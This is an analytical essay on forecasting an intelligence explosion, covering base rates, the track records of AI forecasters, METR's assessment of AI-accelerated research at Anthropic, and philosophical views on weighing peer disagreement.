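World economic growth has accelerated sharply about twice, with the spread of farming roughly 10,000 years ago and with industry roughly 250 years ago. Two accelerations in 10,000 years imply about a 0.5% chance of another in the next 25. But the economist Robin Hanson has used the timing of past revolutions to argue that another is due, and measuring the time between accelerations by economic growth instead of years can give a much higher figure. If, for illustration, an acceleration comes once every eight doublings of the world economy, and the economy doubles in the next 25 years, the chance of an acceleration in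 that period is 12.5%.

Past technologies provide another comparison. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers and machine tools to make better machine tools, but progress did not become ten times faster within five years. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that haven't happened yet, puts the chance that the next such technology will cause that speedup at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* that did not. The chance is about 8% with ten technologies on the list and about 2% with 50, and nobody can say which list is correct.

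The same problem arises even when the facts are certain. In the nuclear forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues counted five changes of status within 25 years among 42 questions, a base rate of 12%. But they had asked only about plausible candidates. If they had included all 200 or so countries in both years, the same five changes would have given a base rate of about 1%.

Believers can object that none of these comparisons includes a technology that does research by itself. Sceptics can answer that every new technology has some feature that earlier ones lacked, yet most didn't transform the pace of progress. Armstrong and Sotala complain that models built on past revolutions rarely state their assumptions, which leaves readers to decide whether the comparison feels right.

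Base rates still help to show how strong the other evidence in an argument must be. To reach 40%, someone who starts at 12.5% needs evidence that is about five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, while someone who starts at 0.5% needs evidence that is more than 130 times as likely. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence on AI research and still disagree about the explosion, because one got their base rate by counting doublings and the other by counting years.

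## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

No group of forecasters has been consistently right. In 2022 experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated how well AI would do on tests by 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, then overestimated how much AI would improve during 2025. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This surprised even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion. None of these results settles whether automated research could keep speeding itself up.

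### What experts and superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also included short-term questions. In September 2025 the institute published the results for those whose answers were known by then. For three of them, forecasters predicted the best AI system's score by mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another question was about an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025.

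| What happened | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four stem from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so a fairer ratio is something like three to one. The experts didn't foresee the Olympiad result either, giving it less than a one-in-ten chance.

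The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects such as climate technology. Accuracy was also unrelated to people's beliefs about long-term risk, so the tournament gives no reason to trust worried people over unworried ones, or the reverse. It does weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI, because they did worst on the questions closest to the subject.

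AI researchers have also been too cautious about some language tasks. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could arguably do so by 2023. Their date for translation, 2024, looks roughly right. These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so a researcher who got them wrong could still be right that research has diminishing returns.

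Whether AI has already overtaken a more recent forecast depends on the measure. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. METR's benchmark for such tasks rates them by how long they take a skilled person. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at four hours. Newer models score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among the models METR tested, task length doubled with every five points on that index. By that rule of thumb, OpenAI's models should now manage about nine hours, and the forecast for 2030 would have come true four years early. But Naam mainly argues that the rule fails badly for real work, where he finds the figure at OpenAI to be 16 minutes.

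### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

Forecasters who expect an explosion have rarely made predictions that anyone can check within a year. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is an exception. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of its authors, compared each numerical prediction with what happened. It found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario overall, so a change the scenario fitted into twelve months would take about eighteen. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

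| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% (from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Pace set at 1 | 0.66 or 1.04 |

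The last row has two figures because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph's curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model, which the curve should have shown. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives between 58% and 66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the grouped figure, which was less flattering to them, and published the spreadsheet.

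Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey also expected too much from coding tests. They predicted a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of the year, and the best system reached 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So the tendency to underestimate AI on the 2022 questions does not hold for all later forecasts.

The scenario went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, counted from April 2025, those steps would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, which is still fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This grading doesn't vindicate people who thought an explosion would take many decades, because the scenario's dates for the explosion haven't arrived yet.

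The item that matters most for the feedback loop is how much AI helps AI research. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this help was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. Nine months later, they judged it to be five months ahead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to extra precautions once AI has dramatically accelerated its own progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,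 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible.

Anthropic invited METR to check. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

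In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers and code volume. METR also held about fifteen interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

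The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the journalists Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

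Three unreleased models contributed to this result. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi points out that someone who knew only the public models could reasonably have seen one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

Bot Mutiny reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

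The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, the ratio is 1.9. But if 2023 to 2025 was a slow patch and the normal rate was 13 points a year, the ratio is only about 1.5. This could also affect Anthropic's threshold, which refers to the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much.

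Based on all they had seen, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with a clear right answer). They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and they disagreed somewhat among themselves.

### How much of it was AI?

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so cannot explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, says that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted.

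The public can't check this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it found most informative, including most of the argument for the 80%. METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions for Anthropic but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not reach 80%.

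Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to report fast progress. It also had a reason to understate its progress, because admitting to a twofold speed-up triggers its own precautions. METR found that Anthropic's public report from August understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

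Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

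METR has good reasons for that caution. METR (2026) describes an experiment from early 2025 in which AI made experienced software developers take 19% *longer* on tasks, and the developers' own estimates of their gains were quite unreliable. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true gain could have been larger, because the experiment was missing some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain. In a survey METR published in May (METR 2026), respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

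METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a newer experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports. Researchers gave all participants the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that newer models can make research tasks considerably quicker than older ones did, but it was a pilot with only one task. One would expect AI to help most on tasks like this, where progress is easy to measure, and nobody knows how much of a laboratory's work resembles it.

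### How surprising was a twofold speed-up?

Most outside forecasters had expected much less. thezvi reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked four times as fast. In July, however, METR researcher Kwa (2026) reported that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. All his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

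The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, made new forecasts less than three months before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

When a model makes an observation this unlikely, either the model or the observation is probably wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model was wrong, although they could not establish why. The possibility that the observation was wrong deserves more attention than they gave it. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. So the cautious forecasts failed badly if METR's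 central estimate is right, but they held up if its low estimate is right.

Forecasts from the earlier pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute can't be scored yet. The question resolves yes only if AI progress runs three times as fast for two years before 2029, so the two years must begin by the start of 2027. A twofold speed-up at one company is not enough, but further acceleration during 2027 and 2028 could still raise the average to three.

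After the report, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

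Several simple extrapolations support the new date. Extending the recent pace linearly gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has taken over give late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its main model that were consistent with a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027.

These methods are less independent than they look. All of them rely on data from Anthropic, and two of the strongest depend on METR's estimate or on the same recent trend. If Anthropic's recent gains came partly from a research breakthrough that won't recur, most of the forecast dates would be too early. Lifland and colleagues also moved their dates much later and then much earlier within a year, which suggests that anyone using their forecasts should allow for another large revision.

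### What the speed-up implies about researchers

If overall progress has doubled, Cotra argues, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. With computing power growing as before, progress doubles only if algorithms improve three times as fast:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

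If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the figure to about ten, which means AI would have to let every researcher at Anthropic do ten days' work in one.

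Cotra finds it striking that this agrees with the twelvefold gain that staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR considered those reports very weak and the answer depends heavily on the assumed square root. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible, given the modest gains in METR's controlled experiments, should also conclude that the speed-up is less than twofold or that AI's share is below 80%. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence either.

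Her calculation also supports an argument for the sceptics. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, adding labour has little effect, and doubling the pace again would take a far larger increase. Cotra replies that AI may supply such an increase. If models keep improving and each improvement speeds up the next, an extrapolation that she calls naive gives superintelligence within a year.

### Task records from OpenAI and Google

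Naam, who had argued in September that no explosion was under way, replied with data from inside other companies. In September OpenAI published its AI systems' success rates on its researchers' real tasks, by task length and month, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind published similar figures for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

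Estimates that start from benchmarks are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. People who expect an explosion can answer that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a couple of years at the pace of the benchmarks. Naam therefore puts more weight on the rate of change. From June to October, the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted, and if that continues, the gap will widen.

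Differences in measurement explain some of the gap. METR rates a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. An 80% success rate is also hard to reach when some requests are impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers assign are too vague for anyone to complete, a perfect AI would score 85%, and a very good one might reach 80% only on trivial tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for this, and says his overall conclusions hardly depend on the size of the adjustment.

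The slow growth is harder to dismiss, though researchers' habits may account for part of it. As people come to trust an AI system, they give it harder tasks of the same length, so its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. METR's experiments with developers had a related problem when the tasks that suited AI best dropped out of the sample.

Naam's data and METR's estimate don't contradict each other directly. The task records measure what AI can finish reliably by itself, and METR heard at Anthropic that the acceleration came mainly from AI *assisting* people. An unreliable assistant can still save a lot of time. Take a task that needs an hour of a researcher's work, and an AI that completes it half the time. If checking the result takes ten minutes, and the researcher does the task herself when the AI fails, the average cost is

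10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes,

which makes her 1.5 times as fast. The same AI would be useless in a laboratory without people, because half of its work would be wrong and nobody would be there to notice.

Naam also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. He writes that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR says it looked at staff numbers and many kinds of computing power and still favoured AI as the main cause, but its reasons are among the passages Anthropic removed.

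### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research now has fairly good support, at least for one company and for tasks that are easy to check, but showing that the loop sustains itself requires different evidence.

A single doubling of the pace, whatever the cause, would make a graph of progress bend once and continue as a steeper straight line, while a self-reinforcing loop would keep bending it upwards. METR's published measurement compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope after it, so it doesn't show which pattern progress has followed.

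Lifland and colleagues try a rising speed-up, from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, but those two values fit very different futures. If the speed-up is multiplied by the same factor every six months (1.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.42), it reaches tenfold in mid-2029. If instead the amount above the normal pace of 1 grows by a constant factor every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the speed-up is about 3.5 in May 2027 and almost tenfold by November 2027. If the speed-up has already levelled off, it stays at 1.7.

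Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose stock of chips grows every year is a poor test of whether software progress could accelerate without more chips, which is the condition under which the returns to research decide the outcome. Even a company with returns too low to sustain a feedback loop could show a twofold speed-up for a while, as AI takes over one kind of task after another.

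METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic within the next twelve months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It added that its view of the obstacles had changed several times as more information came in, and that it was not confident in its latest view. This is mild evidence against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments is about to halt the loop. We can infer little from it about what would happen once AI did all the research, because people still make the most important contributions to training new models at Anthropic.

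## What should be made of a view more explosive than the average researcher's?

Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is much more likely than the average researcher does should usually move some way towards the average. How far depends on how reliable she and the other researchers are, and on whether she has evidence that they lack. A forecaster who puts the probability at 85% and learns that the survey average is 43% could reasonably end up at 53%, 67% or 81%.

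### How unusual is such a view?

A credence of 70% in the explosion argument is above average, but many researchers are at least that confident. If answers were spread evenly within each range of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 19% of respondents gave the argument at least 70%, about 7% gave it at least 85%, and about 2% gave it at least 95%. The median was about 43%.

To get from 43% to 70%, a person needs evidence that is about three times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong. Reaching 85% takes a factor of 7.5, and reaching 99% takes a factor of about 130. A researcher at 70% therefore differs from the average by one moderately strong piece of evidence. Justifying 99% takes far stronger evidence than the existing estimates of the returns to research provide, because the ranges of those estimates include values on both sides of the dividing line.

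People can describe a very fast explosion without being nearly certain it will happen. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, the researcher Tom Davidson said that once AI could do all the work of the staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, a thousandfold improvement in its capabilities within a year was a "natural, kind of conservative default", unless companies deliberately slowed down. In his later model with Houlden, which measures progress differently, the chance of more than three years' progress in one year was only about 60%.

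A researcher can expect an explosion soon without being unusually confident in the argument for one. Suppose one researcher gives the argument a 70% chance of being right but gives AI only a 20% chance of taking over research within ten years. Her credence that AI will do so and set off an explosion is 14%. A colleague who gives the argument 43% and automation 90% arrives at 39%. He will sound far more alarming about the coming decade. But his opinion of the feedback loop is exactly average, so anyone who wants to challenge him should ask about his date for automation.

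### Equal weight for equals

Philosophers have argued at length about how to respond when someone equally capable disagrees. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. He calls someone your epistemic peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree. On his view, when you do disagree with a peer, you should give yourself a 50% chance of being the one who is right.

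Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races. Suppose you decide that whenever you and your friend disagree, you are 70% likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, you would be practically certain that you had the better record and were therefore the better judge, even though neither of you had been told who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd, and it is hard to see how anyone who defends giving their own opinion extra weight can avoid this conclusion.

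Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a restaurant bill to reach a similar conclusion. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen says each should become much less confident, and should use grounds independent of the disputed reasoning to judge who probably made the mistake. The friend who got $43, for example, may not argue "it's $43, so she must have slipped", because that relies on the calculation in dispute.

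Such grounds sometimes exist. If the friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner can keep his own answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic and the friend evidently didn't do it. By the same rule, someone who expects an explosion can't dismiss a sceptic by saying that the returns to research exceed 1, if that is what they disagree about. But she can discount his view if he has overlooked the possibility that AI would enlarge the research workforce.

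Giving equal weight to each side in every dispute among clever people seems to rule out confident opinions on politics, philosophy or anything else of interest. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever Beth is. If Ann set aside all those questions at once, she would have no settled basis for judging Beth's reliability in ethics.

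Believers and sceptics about the explosion could each say the same. They disagree about computing power, benchmarks and research judgement, so each can regard the other as wrong about most of what matters. But their dispute is much less bound up with other disagreements than Ann and Beth's. Both sides accept the same mathematics and read the same papers, and events have settled some related questions, such as how soon AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. Elga accepts that people with this much common ground should give each other's views significant weight.

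Christensen is more willing to accept the loss of confidence. He argues that disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at judging it, and that confidence should be low in those conditions. Those conditions describe the debate about an intelligence explosion fairly well.

### What the evidence supports

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that equal weight ignores the original evidence once people have formed opinions based on it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One peer judges it correctly and says 20%, and the other misjudges it and says 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, whatever credence the evidence supports.

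Kelly adds a case in which two peers agree too readily. The evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. They split the difference at 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now reasonable, even though neither peer had good grounds for a high credence before. Two enthusiasts at a laboratory, or two skeptics in a university department, could reach an unsupported compromise in the same way.

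Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which the right response to disagreement depends on all of a person's evidence, including both the original evidence and what other people made of it. So someone who has judged the original evidence well may revise their view less than someone who has judged it badly.

The difficulty is that both people believe they have judged it well. Christensen imagines a doctor who learns, after working out a dose, that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She may be in the other 1%, but she can't tell, so she should still ask someone to check the dose. A peer's disagreement is also a reason to suspect a mistake, though a weaker one.

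Kelly better explains what makes a credence well supported, but Christensen's argument is more useful to someone who doesn't know whether her own credence is well supported. A forecaster can follow both to some extent by treating the survey as evidence about her own reliability while continuing to examine the research. A credence of 99% is hard to defend on either view, because giving heavy weight to peers' opinions would lower it, and the original evidence isn't strong enough to support it even when weighted heavily.

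Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. Two people with credences of 70% and 68% might both be reasonable, in which case neither needs to adjust. Christensen answers that when opinions are far enough apart, at least one person has probably made a mistake, even if the evidence permits a range of reasonable credences. The gap between 85% and 43% is surely large enough to worry about.

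Many philosophers criticize the equal weight view, and Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who holds it would have to lose confidence in it, because some of their peers reject it. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, later work has been largely critical of conciliation, the general policy of moving one's credence towards that of people who disagree. The policy could still be right, but its defenders are in a poor position to insist on splitting the difference exactly.

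### Modesty and its critics

Lewis (2017), in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, extends conciliation to almost every question. He argues that a person should give her own opinion no more weight than that of any one peer, so her credence should depend almost entirely on the balance of opinion among her peers and people better placed than she is. If two equally capable people share all their reasons and still disagree, an outsider has no ground for siding with either. Lewis sees no reason why either of the two should favour an opinion merely because it is her own.

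The worry about being outvoted seems less troubling in simple cases. Elga says that if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you independently get a different answer, you should become extremely confident that they are right. But the views of AI researchers who read the same papers are not fully independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 99 separate calculations.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, objects that a consensus deserves deference only where somebody would gain by correcting it. A trader can profit by buying an underpriced share, which raises its price, but no similar mechanism corrects a central bank. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he judged far too tight. He thought he could reasonably side with the economists who criticised it, because its officials had little to gain personally from getting the policy right.

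An AI researcher who completes a survey also loses nothing if she is wrong about an explosion in the 2040s, and nobody can profit by correcting the average. Survey results therefore lack the incentive for accuracy that makes market prices hard to beat. But the dissenter usually lacks that incentive too, so its absence is a reason to doubt the average without being evidence that the dissenter has done better. Yudkowsky could point to economists whose general theory had been tested on other countries, whereas nobody has tested a theory of fully automated research.

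Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that people should doubt themselves because cranks feel equally sure. He argues that a dreamer may believe he is awake, but that doesn't mean a person who is awake can't tell. This is a fair reply to a demand for total deference. It is little help to a forecaster who puts the chance of an explosion at 85%, because it is much harder to tell how strongly the research supports an explosion than to tell whether she is awake.

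Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, questions whether there are any experts to defer to, because no established field specialises in forecasting when AI will transform the world (*AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand*, 2021). AI researchers build and study systems, and economists study growth, but neither profession trains its members to make that forecast. An unusual view about the timing therefore doesn't contradict an expert consensus the way denying human-caused climate change does.

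His point also applies to an intelligence explosion, even though a few organisations now work on it full-time. It weakens Lewis's case for deference, because an average respondent is at most a peer on this subject. But it also weakens support for the explosive view, since no body of experts has tested and accepted that view either.

### A worked example

Return to the forecaster who gives the explosion argument 85% and learns that the survey average is 43%. Her odds are 5.67 and the survey's are 0.754, and their log-odds are 1.73 and −0.28. Three rules give these results:

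| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight in log-odds | (1.73 − 0.28) ÷ 2 = 0.73 | 67% |
| One fifth of the weight on the forecaster | 0.2 × 1.73 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.12 | 53% |
| Multiplying the odds | 5.67 × 0.754 = 4.27 | 81% |

It makes sense for a forecaster to give the survey average the same weight as her own view if she and the researchers surveyed are judging the same evidence and she thinks the average is about as reliable as she is. This counts hundreds of researchers as one peer, which is reasonable only if their errors are almost perfectly correlated.

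Giving her view a weight of one fifth also assumes shared evidence, but it counts the survey as four independent peers. If the researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the value used earlier as an illustration, hundreds of researchers would count as between three and four independent peers, so one fifth is a plausible weight for a forecaster with no special advantage.

Multiplying the odds suits people who have different evidence. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose this rule as a practical shortcut. In principle, a person should estimate how likely her peer would be to hold his credence if the claim were true and if it were false, then update on those likelihoods. Few people could do this for everyone they meet, but under certain simple assumptions about the likelihoods, multiplying the odds gives the same result. *Updating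 on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the rule as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

The rule can leave both people more confident than either was before, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. If the second opinion were 60% instead of 43%, the rule would raise the forecaster's probability from 85% to 89%, while giving both opinions equal weight would lower it to 74%. The rise is correct if the other person found separate evidence that mildly favours an explosion. If both had read the same paper, the rule would count that paper twice.

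The 81% result also assumes that both started at 50%, which makes a credence of 43% slight evidence against the argument. If both started at 10%, the researchers now at 43% must have seen evidence in favour. Dividing the product of their odds by the shared starting odds of one to nine then gives odds of about 38 to 1, or 97%. The survey doesn't record its respondents' starting credences.

Treating the survey as a single source of separate evidence is another large assumption. If ten researchers at 43% each had evidence that nobody else had seen, they would pull the forecaster down to 25%. But most of the evidence about an intelligence explosion is public, so averaging is the better rule for most people. Unless she has something new, the forecaster should probably end up between 53% and 67%.

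### What should decide the weight?

The best reason to stay well above the average researcher's estimate is having information that other researchers lack. Elga discusses someone who trusts a weather forecaster's judgement but has secretly seeded the clouds. The forecaster gives rain a 5% chance. The cloud-seeder should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding.

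An employee at an AI company can reason in the same way. Suppose he has seen confidential results that are three times as likely if the explosion argument is right as if it is wrong. If the average researcher saw them, her credence should rise from 43% to 69%, so he can hold 69% without claiming better judgement than anyone else. But the results must bear on the disputed question. Evidence that AI now saves researchers time is weaker support for the claim that a feedback loop could sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips.

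The survey is also three years old. A forecaster who knows about METR's report on Anthropic has evidence that no respondent had in October 2023, which may explain part of the gap between them. If everything published since then doubles the odds, the old average of 43% becomes 60%. The doubling is a guess, and researchers' answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023 despite the arrival of ChatGPT.

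Someone who has spent a long time on the question deserves some credit for it, especially since so few respondents had thought hard even about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. But long study can also make a person better at defending the opinion she began with. Christensen notes that people know how carefully they have thought about something but often can't tell how carefully others have. That can be a legitimate reason to trust oneself more, but it can also lead someone to underestimate work she never saw.

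A view more explosive than the average researcher's deserves more weight if the person who holds it has a good forecasting record on similar questions. Correctly predicting how much AI would speed up research in 2026 counts for more than correctly predicting AI's exam scores. No group's record so far is consistent enough to settle the matter.

A forecaster should also be able to name her cruxes and say how much each would change her estimate. Suppose she puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at 85% and thinks there is a 70% chance that AI progress will speed up again by 2028. If she would drop to 60% without the speed-up, then to be consistent she must rise to about 96% with it. If she expects to stay at 85% whatever happens, she either thinks that nothing observable by 2028 bears on the question or hasn't thought about what would.

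A financial motive is a reason to give a person's opinion less weight when it serves that motive and more weight when it goes against it. Suppose a neutral observer would report a high credence 80% of the time if the evidence favoured an explosion and 20% of the time if it didn't. Her high credence multiplies the odds by four. An employee whose shares gain value from talk of an explosion might report a high credence 95% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so his multiplies the odds by only 1.9. But a low credence from him divides the odds by ten (50% against 5%), while one from her divides them by four (80% against 20%).

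Specialists can largely agree because of who chooses to specialise, even if studying the subject has taught them nothing. Suppose 29% of 10,000 researchers find the argument for an intelligence explosion convincing, and one in ten of them goes on to study it, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. The specialists will then be 290 people who were already convinced and 71 who were not, so about 80% will accept the argument even though nobody has changed their mind.

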